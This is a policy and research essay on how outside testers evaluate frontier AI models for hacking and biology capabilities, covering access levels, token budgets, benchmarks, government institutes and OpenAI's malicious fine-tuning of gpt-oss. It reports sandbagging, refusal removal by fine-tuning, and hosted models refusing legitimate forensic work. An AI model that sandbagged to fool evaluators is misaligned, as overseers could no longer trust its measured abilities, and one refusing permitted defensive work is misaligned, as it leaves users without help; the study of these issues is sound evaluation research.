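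The levels are meant to fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3. The code is more specific about time, with at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues also read the code as requiring companies to let outside evaluators use the versions with the fewest safeguards, reasoning included, to monitor a model after its release. They infer that evaluators should get the same versions before release, because the security risks are about the same. This seems reasonable, but a company could dispute it, and Charnock and colleagues admit that the code is open to interpretation.

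In 2025, outside evaluators got much less than 20 days. Anthropic gave them about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Sonnet 4.5, and AISI was one of the evaluators that had to hurry. But during a longer window, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators will have tested something other than the released product.

### What each level stops testers from missing

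A test gives a false negative when it misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Customers testing a closed model can get false negatives because the model refuses, a filter blocks the answer, or the developer limits how many requests an account may send. AL1 removes the refusals and filters. It also lets testers read the model's reasoning, which helps them distinguish inability from deliberate underperformance.

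AL1 testers still learn only from the answers the model happens to give, so they can miss rare ones. Suppose a model gives usable dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times will see none about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but a million requests from the public would produce about 100 successes. At AL2, the tester can work with token probabilities. If the service returns them for text that the tester supplies, the tester can multiply them to get the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear. But the tester has to know the dangerous answer already, and the model could word it in many ways.

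AL2 also allows further training, which can bring out abilities that prompting did not. Such a finding matters more if attackers could retrain the model too. Charnock and colleagues consider further training especially valuable for testing models that users can modify, either because the weights are open or because the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. If customers can't retrain a closed model, an ability that appears only after retraining matters mostly if someone steals the weights.

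The hardest false negative to catch is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model that sandbags well gives the same answers as a weak model, so reading more answers may not help. AL3 testers can look for signs of sandbagging in the model's activations, or alter the activations and see whether its performance improves. The evidence for these methods comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model, so their view that AL3 would give the most accurate results for the strongest models is plausible but untested.

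More access also carries risks. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, an evaluator who works for several companies may pass one company's methods to another, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a real attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks, for instance with an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, and that AL2 is feasible today. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have let AISI and CAISI test several versions of their filters and have shared the filters' scores and known weaknesses. AISI and CAISI are government bodies, however, so this is weaker evidence that a company would do the same for a university.

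### What a download leaves out

Someone who downloads an open model gets close to AL3 model access on the first day. They can retrain the model, read its activations and send it as many requests as their hardware allows, with nobody watching. They also keep the file, so another group can repeat the test on the same model years later.

Outside testers can still have worse information than at AL1. Irregular had to infer from GLM-5.3's output that the model was recalling memorised code while looking for bugs, whereas Z.ai could have searched the training data. Outsiders also can't know whether the developer's own tests found something more alarming than the published results, or which dangerous topics the developer removed before training. More access to the model doesn't solve this, because nobody can recover the list of training documents from the weights.

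Some of the missing information would be easy to provide. Z.ai published its recommended settings for GLM-5.2, and CAISI avoided a harness fault by following them. Giving testers time before release is harder, because a developer that publishes weights early for testing has already released the model. It has to share the weights with a few chosen testers first, as Z.ai did when it delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Only selected security partners got this early access, and it lasted about ten business days, half of the EU code's minimum.

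### Testing a closed model as a customer

SaferAI gave offensive cyber tasks to both GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. Any comparison of the two models on that benchmark must therefore use incomplete results or another evaluator's.

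CAISI and AISI avoided this difficulty when they compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, because the American models again had their system-level safeguards switched off. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, which a customer would have trouble reproducing.

When a model refuses some tasks, a tester can honestly report its ability as a range. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks, fails 15 and refuses 40. Its true ability is 45% if it could have done none of the refused tasks, and 85% if it could have done all of them. Dropping the refused tasks and reporting 45 out of 60, or 75%, assumes that the refused tasks are no harder than the others, which is risky because models tend to refuse whatever looks most dangerous. The range widens as the model refuses more tasks, and runs from 0% to 100% if it refuses them all.

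Refusals also hinder ordinary defensive work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted help analysing logs after a security breach. According to F5, a security vendor, Hugging Face first tried hosted models, but they refused legitimate forensic requests, so its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

For testing safeguards, though, a customer account is the right kind of access. An attacker without inside help faces the same refusals as SaferAI, and those refusals are part of what makes Opus 4.7 less useful to criminals. As Henry Papadatos of SaferAI put it, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". But refusing benchmark prompts is easier than resisting a person who is trying to get around the refusals. To test that resistance, outsiders have to attack the model, which can get them into trouble.

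### Bans, lawsuits and the safe-harbor proposal

Companies generally forbid customers to seek harmful output for any reason, including research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers who break a company's usage policy also break its terms of service, so the company can close their accounts or sue them. They note that companies had already suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can end all of a researcher's work on that model, including work unrelated to red-teaming.

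According to Longpre and colleagues, fear of this changes what people study. Researchers may pick milder attacks over the ones that matter most, or share a serious finding only with close contacts, so others can't check it. Some companies run researcher access programmes, but the authors had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its programmes. Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. It is good evidence that the problems exist, but it can't show how common they are.

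"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would protect their accounts from suspension. A criminal could falsely claim to be a researcher, however. A court or a company can judge good faith afterwards by what the person did, but an automated system that suspends accounts has to decide immediately. The paper therefore suggests that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

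Existing American policy covers part of the legal risk. In 2022 the Justice Department issued guidelines advising prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The guidelines cover only criminal charges, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. They also define security research as finding security flaws in computers, which may not include checking whether a chatbot will help with a weapon. Longpre and colleagues therefore widened the definition in their own proposal.

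The idea has had support since then, including from Bommasani and colleagues, but the federal government has had other priorities. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has no exception for good-faith research. That should not matter to a researcher who attacks only their own test network, since they have permission to do so, but it may matter more to someone who probes a company's live service.

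Companies, meanwhile, have promised more access for testers they choose. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an agreement with Trump on voluntary standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that they agreed on 3 December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, although the accord is not binding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

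Auditors could get much better access than universities do. But a company that hires its own auditor can choose an agreeable one, and Bommasani and colleagues would class such contractors as second-party testers. An audit agreement also doesn't help researchers who weren't invited to take part.

Even a perfect safe harbor would leave outsiders below AL1. It would protect SaferAI's account while SaferAI tried to get Opus 4.7 to comply, but the model would still refuse. To measure capability, outsiders need the helpful-only version or the ability to turn off the filters, and a promise not to sue doesn't give them either.

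### Governments can lose access too

Government testers get better access to models than universities do, but the UK's AISI has no legal right to that access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute depends on AI companies' goodwill and that only new legislation would change this.

In September 2026, the companies' willingness to share models was not enough to guarantee access. On the 22nd, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both firms not to give their new models to AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it by saying that "they're American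 companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. This was the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, explains that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer. Both reports rely on unnamed sources or on another newspaper, and neither company answered reporters' questions before publication.

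Seventeen days is long enough to matter because frontier companies now release models every few weeks, and a pre-release test can't be made up later. Once the new models were public, AISI could presumably have opened an account like any other customer, but that would have put a national institute in the same position as SaferAI. By contrast, AISI didn't need anyone's permission to test GLM-5.2.

CAISI, the American center, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have recently been reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about its independence. Good access is less useful to the public if politicians can influence what the testers look for or publish. The published assessments of GLM-5.2 show no sign of such influence, but they came out months before the new reporting line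 became known.

These episodes support having several centralized testers in different countries. They give little reason to replace those testers with universities, which would not have had early access in the first place.

### The US framework for testing hacking skills

The White House's authority over early access comes from the same June order, Executive Order 14409, and is mostly limited to requesting it. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up two things, with advice from NIST and others.

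One is a classified process for benchmarking AI models' advanced cyber abilities. The head of the NSA uses it to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, officials are to share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so outsiders might see some results but can't repeat the tests.

The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using any of this to require a licence or permit for releasing a model. Google, Microsoft and others had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security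 purposes, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

The American period is a maximum and the European one a minimum, although they are almost the same length, since 30 days contain about 21 business days. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and the law firm A&O Shearman sees the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. The American period also ends with the release to trusted partners, so the public may get the model some time later.

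The order set the framework's outline, but the details are secret. A White House official said the administration had finished the framework by the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*. Conner lists what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, despite the order's ban on a formal one.

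It is uncertain whether the order covers open-weight models, because it refers to "AI models" throughout and never distinguishes open from closed. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, citing three people familiar with the policy. No official text confirms this, but it is consistent with *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), which found in September that the White House had largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework.

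An exemption for open models would be easier to defend on practical grounds than on grounds of risk. A Chinese company is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, and CAISI can download the weights once they are released. But an open release is the only kind that nobody can undo, so an early test would help most there. If the report is right, American open models can reach the public without any government cyber test, and everyone from the NSA to a graduate student starts testing on the same day. Distributed testers would then have a larger role with open models, because nobody with better access would have tested them first.

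The framework also covers only hacking. The order's benchmarking process does not cover a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, though CAISI tests for this under separate agreements.

### Whether open models can stand in for closed ones

Universities and other outsiders that can't get proper access to closed models could test open ones instead and use the results as a rough estimate of what the closed models can do. The argument for this is that open models trail closed ones by only a few months and outsiders can examine them as thoroughly as they like.

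The months-long lag between closed and open models makes it harder to estimate a closed model's ability from an open one. Let C(t) be the ability of the best closed model at time t, and let L be the lag, so that the best open model has ability C(t − L). To estimate C(t) from the open model, the tester must add the progress closed models have made in the last L months, which the tester hasn't observed. Extrapolating from past progress works if progress is steady, but if there has been a jump, the estimate will be too low by the size of the jump.

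Model capabilities jumped in 2026, and Kimi K3 shows how badly a stand-in for the leading American models could have misled people. In tests by CAISI and AISI, it did not gain full control of the target, the top level of attack, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Someone who had only this result and treated the tasks as independent would conclude with 95% confidence that such models succeed on at most about 7% of similar tasks (1 − 0.05^(1/41)). The Decoder reports that the leading American models succeeded on 20 of the 41, or 49%.

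The lag also depends on what the tester measures. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on cyber tasks, but CAISI found its overall abilities similar to those of a closed model from six months earlier, in December 2025. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI wrote itself so that no model could have trained on it. So a tester can't apply the lag from one field to another. Measuring any lag also requires privileged access to the closed models, so the stand-in method depends on centralized testing even when it works.

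Even a perfect estimate would come too late for the developer's release decision. By the time GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, Opus 4.6 had been public for four months, so Anthropic could not have used tests of GLM-5.2 to decide whether to release Opus 4.6. Testing the open model also doesn't measure the closed model's filters, as SaferAI's two very different experiences show.

Open models are more useful as stand-ins for closed ones in two narrower ways. Researchers can develop methods on open models, as they have with white-box testing, and offer those methods to people with access to closed models. They can also treat an open model's success as evidence about closed models. If GLM-5.3 can build a working exploit, the best closed models very probably can too, since they have generally been ahead. A failure isn't informative in the same way, because a closed model might still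 succeed.

How late the results are also depends on whose abilities matter. Fasano and colleagues judged GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but as a forecast of what Mythos Preview could do, tests of GLM-5.3 were four months late. Most criminals could not use Mythos Preview in April, though, while anyone could download GLM-5.3 once its weights were out. For a hospital or bank that wants to know what an ordinary attacker can now do, the open model is the one to test, and outsiders already have almost everything they need to test it.

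## Drawing out a model's full ability: budgets, fine-tuning and cost

The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can affect its score more than the choice of model does. SaferAI reportedly gave the downloadable GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 the same 101 hard tasks from CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known flaw by writing an input that triggers it. With a limit of 2 million tokens, GLM-5.2 reproduced 36.6% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 reproduced 55.4%. With a limit of 50 million, GLM-5.2 reproduced 76.2% and GPT-5.5 reproduced 88.1%.

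If SaferAI had stopped at 2 million tokens, it would have reported that GLM-5.2 failed on nearly two-thirds of the flaws. That result would accurately describe what the model can do for about a dollar per flaw. But the larger budget costs about $23 per flaw at the price AISI estimated for its cyber range, 46 cents per million tokens, and that would not deter many criminals. GLM-5.2 with the larger budget also beat GPT-5.5 with the smaller one by 21 percentage points, so a tester who gave the two models unequal budgets could rank them in the wrong order.

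The gap between the models shrank from 19 points to 12 as the budget grew because GPT-5.5 was running out of tasks to solve, not because GLM-5.2 was catching up. Odds (successes divided by failures) are a fairer comparison here, and GPT-5.5's odds were 2.2 times GLM-5.2's at the small budget and 2.3 times at the large one. Similarly, when AISI raised its own limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 narrow tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models as before. In both cases, the small-budget results showed roughly how far apart the models were, even though they were a poor guide to what the models could do.

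### Prompts, tools and token budgets

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common ways to elicit better performance from a finished model. Testers can prompt it to plan or to split the task into parts, give it tools such as a command line, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more compute in training would have. It also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so even experienced teams have to relearn some of it as models change.

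Small differences in prompting can affect a model's scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on competition mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that only asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score in a fixed format. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower.

The token budget used to matter less. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, reports that many older models soon lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so a longer run mostly added cost. Models from November 2025 onwards can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

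Success in AISI's tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If GLM-5.2 improved this way on CyberGym, it gained about 8.5 points per doubling (39.6 points over a 25-fold increase in budget, or 4.6 doublings) and would have reached GPT-5.5's low-budget score at about 9 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same logarithmic pattern on cyber ranges, with no plateau at the budgets tested. While the curve is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

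For long tasks, one long attempt is not equivalent to several short ones that use the same total number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", its 32-step range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would presumably all have failed, while a single run of 100 million might have succeeded.

The token budget also affects forecasts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it extrapolates beyond AISI's narrow task set, in which the longest task takes a person 12 hours. But the trend over the past year's models was also about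 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a lab that keeps its old budget to make results comparable may underestimate how fast models are improving.

More tokens don't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a medical test, the scores of every model AISI ran levelled off within the usual token budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see if it works. A model answering a question about laboratory technique gets no such feedback, so a small budget may be enough.

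### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Further training takes more skill and money than any of these methods, but an attacker with an open-weight model can do it too. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to train the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further.

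They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a terminal, security tools and a browser that blocked sites with solutions. They saved the professional-level challenges for the final test.

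The training worked much better in biology than in hacking. Biology scores rose considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at the work. On tests run with SecureBio, the trained model was about level with OpenAI's closed o3 and, with browsing, about 3 to 5 points ahead of the open model DeepSeek R1-0528. On professional hacking challenges, its score rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach.

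Retrying helped, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that solving 75% of the professional set at least once would take 367 attempts per challenge. Someone looking for flaws in open-source code on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably could not.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field even after this training. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

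OpenAI was judging its own product, but it used a harder test than developers of open models usually had. Those developers had tended to report how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, which reveals little about what someone could do after removing the refusals. OpenAI also gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, not to rival open models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which biased the test against OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little risk.

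The hacking result is less reassuring. Without hints, all the models scored zero on OpenAI's five cyber ranges, so the unaided test wouldn't reveal a modest improvement. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their scaffolds were basic. They cite earlier papers in which agents did better by handing parts of a task to other agents.

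GLM-5.3 is another reason to doubt that further training adds little to hacking ability. Z.ai made it solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and it more than doubled GLM-5.2's score in the Japanese institute's corrected ExploitBench tests. Few attackers could train a model as well as Z.ai can. But if general clumsiness as an agent held gpt-oss back, training on hacking may improve newer models more, because they are much better agents to begin with.

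A university could repeat part of OpenAI's study. The gpt-oss weights are public, and the capture-the-flag challenges came from public competitions. The biology half would be harder to repeat, since OpenAI used some private data, described the training only in outline to avoid helping attackers, and did not release the trained models. Removing refusals is the easier step, and Wallace and colleagues cite many earlier studies that did it to other open models. A university team would have more trouble interpreting training that produced no improvement, because it couldn't easily tell whether gpt-oss had reached its limit or OpenAI's engineers would have trained it better.

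### What AISI and CAISI did not try

The published government tests of GLM-5.2 were much less ambitious. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI just retried it a few times. For most of its agent tests, CAISI used a standard agent from Inspect, AISI's free testing software. It left every model's trained refusals in place.

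For hacking, leaving the refusals in probably made little difference, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. In biology, refusals could matter a great deal. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, while the specially trained version beat OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts.

The two governments' token budgets are also hard to compare. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and AISI's totals count those tokens in full. CAISI adds together all output tokens, 23% of new input tokens and 2% of all input tokens, including reread ones. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 500,000 are new. That is 10.2 million tokens by AISI's count and 515,000 by CAISI's. CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens on CTF-Archive was therefore more generous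 than a direct comparison with AISI's 2.5 million suggests.

A university testing an open model could go further than either government did in these tests, for example by raising the budget and trying several scaffolds.

### What a test costs

At the advertised prices that AISI used, ten range runs of 100 million tokens cost about $850 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

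Failed runs also cost money, so Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. If a model at GLM-5.2's price finishes a range in one of ten runs and a model at Opus's price finishes it in seven of ten, the first costs $460 per success and the second $121. An attacker would do better with the second model, even though each run costs more.

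Narrow tasks are also affordable. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with a 50-million-token limit, and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $4,800. SaferAI's 101 CyberGym tasks would cost about $2,300 with GLM-5.2 at AISI's estimated price, even if every attempt used all 50 million tokens.

A tester who wants full control has to host the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model's 750 gigabytes of weights need six of them, and the usual server has eight. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per chip, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $4,000 a week.

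Retraining the whole model needs far more hardware. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights, the gradients and the training algorithm's records. For GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters, that is 12 terabytes, or 86 H200s before counting any working memory. gpt-oss-120b would need about 14 H200s by the same rule. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need much less memory, but finding no improvement with one of them is weaker evidence that none is possible than finding none after full retraining.

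Building a range can cost much more than running a model on it. If two specialists each cost $200,000 a year and take three months to build a network like "The Last Ones", the total is $100,000, more than 200 times the cost of ten runs with GLM-5.2. These staffing figures are guesses, but even a tenth of that total would far exceed the cost of the runs.

Assembling existing ranges is cheaper. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) offers ten ranges, with 14 challenges in total, as software that runs without a physical network. Several come from public sources such as VulnHub, a collection of deliberately vulnerable systems for people learning to hack. But most are far simpler than AISI's 20-machine network, and a model's training data may include published solutions.

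### What more runs would buy

Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model succeeds s times in n runs, let p = s/n. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for the true success rate, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For one success in ten attempts, the Wilson interval is about 2% to 40%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives −9% to 29%, but a success rate can't be negative. For seven successes in ten attempts, the Wilson interval is about 40% to 89%.

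| Runs | Interval if 10% succeed | Interval if 70% succeed | Cost with GLM-5.2 | Cost with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2–40% | 40–89% | $460 | $850 |
| 40 | 4–23% | 55–82% | $1,840 | $3,400 |
| 100 | 6–17% | 60–78% | $4,600 | $8,500 |

Whether extra runs are worth the money depends on the question. One success is enough to show that a model can finish a range at all. Ten runs per model are enough to distinguish a model that succeeds seven times from one that succeeds once, since two equally good models would differ by that much only about 2% of the time. But ten runs are far too few to distinguish a model that succeeds seven times from one that succeeds five times. A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 28%, which is a serious risk if attackers can keep trying.

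Government testers have this problem too. AISI noted that its samples and Irregular's showed that bigger budgets help, but were too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

More runs don't make up for a token budget that is too small. The $4,600 that pays for 100 full runs with GLM-5.2 would also pay for about 1,000 runs of 10 million tokens each. On "The Last Ones", those runs would probably all fail, since no model has finished it with so few tokens, and the Wilson interval for the success rate would then be 0% to 0.4%. A reader might take this as strong evidence that the model can't do the task, when the tester had only stopped it too early. It makes more sense to try a few long runs first, see where the score stops rising, and spend the remaining money on repeats at that token budget.

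### Money, skill and access

Money isn't a great obstacle to testing an open model as it is. Many research grants could cover the few thousand dollars needed for a large token budget or a week on a rented server. But building a large range could take up a whole grant. Training a model on the scale OpenAI had in mind could cost millions, and few universities would spend that on a single test.

Skill is a more common limit, and governments run into it too. The Japanese institute's harness cut GLM-5.3's score to 0.61. Shared software helps, and in June 2026 the AI Security Institute released parts of the research software behind its evaluations, in addition to Inspect. But someone still has to notice in the logs that a model is stopping too early or a tool is failing, and know what to change. Universities can teach this, although a lab that tests one model a year will get less practice than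 an institute that tests every major release.

Access is the limit that outsiders can't overcome with more spending or skill, since a larger token budget is of little use if a closed model refuses the task. In the biology half of the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues compared their trained model with a helpful-only version of o3. Even if a university had repeated the training perfectly, it would have had to use the ordinary o3 for comparison, which can refuse the tasks.

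## Test sets: what they cover and whether others can repeat the results

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 used two cyber tests: ExploitBench, which drew on work at Carnegie Mellon, and CTF-Archive, which drew on work at Arizona State. CAISI also used science questions from New York University and mathematics problems from student competitions at Stanford and Princeton. Of the nine capability tests, only PortBench, a software-engineering test, was unpublished. CAISI had privileged access to closed models, but anyone could have downloaded most of the test questions.

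### How ExploitBench scores an attack

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives a model a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw. Lee and Brumley criticise earlier benchmarks for treating a crash as a successful attack. A crash shows that the attacker has triggered the flaw, but taking control of the program takes much more work. They therefore award up to 16 flags for each flaw, in five tiers.

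| Tier | Flags | What the model must do | How the software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Reach the code that the patch changed | Records which lines ran |
| Triggering | 3 | Make the flawed version misbehave | Compares it with the fixed version |
| Tools inside V8's sandbox | 4 | Locate, forge, read and overwrite objects | Hides random values in memory |
| Tools outside the sandbox | 5 | Locate, read and overwrite any of the program's memory | Hides random values outside the sandbox |
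| Control | 2 | Redirect the program, then run the attacker's own code | Sets a random target for each attempt |

V8's sandbox isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects. It is separate from the browser's own sandbox, which the test does not include.

Software grades each exploit, without a person or AI model judging the result. For the top flag, the software picks a random name, and the exploit has to rename the program's main thread to match, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. The software also tests each exploit in three rounds with different memory layouts, and the exploit must work in all three. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with memory addresses written into them, and none earned credit that way. Two groups that grade the same exploit should therefore get the same result, although the model may write a different exploit on each run.

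The percentage score makes weak models look better than they are. The two coverage flags are worth 12.5% of the total, and a model can earn them mostly by reading the patch it is given. GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% is about 3.4 flags per flaw, and Mythos Preview's 57.2% is about 9.2. If both models always earned the coverage flags, GLM-5.2 earned 10% of the remaining 14 and Mythos Preview earned 51%. That is a fivefold difference, compared with a factor of 2.7 between the published scores.

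In Lee and Brumley's main experiment, with three runs per flaw, Mythos Preview used 18 of the 41 flaws to gain full control. None of the eight publicly available models gained full control in any run. The university could not have run this comparison alone, because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results.

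Outsiders can repeat the runs with public models. The code and tasks are free, and Lee and Brumley fixed the version of every software component because older benchmarks had become hard to rebuild as their components changed. The 41 tasks take up roughly 80 gigabytes each, or over 3 terabytes in total if they share no files. A full set of 123 runs cost about $800 with GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, and $25,000 with Mythos Preview.

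### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never gained full control of V8 on the benchmark.

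The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step range, with 100 million tokens per run. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once. Four public closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. They added that the range's designers had built in a route to the end. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

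The institutes published these results a week after the model's release. CAISI (2026) finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July but released it on 17 July, a month after that model came out. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. Universities have their own reasons for delay, but they don't need a minister's permission to publish.

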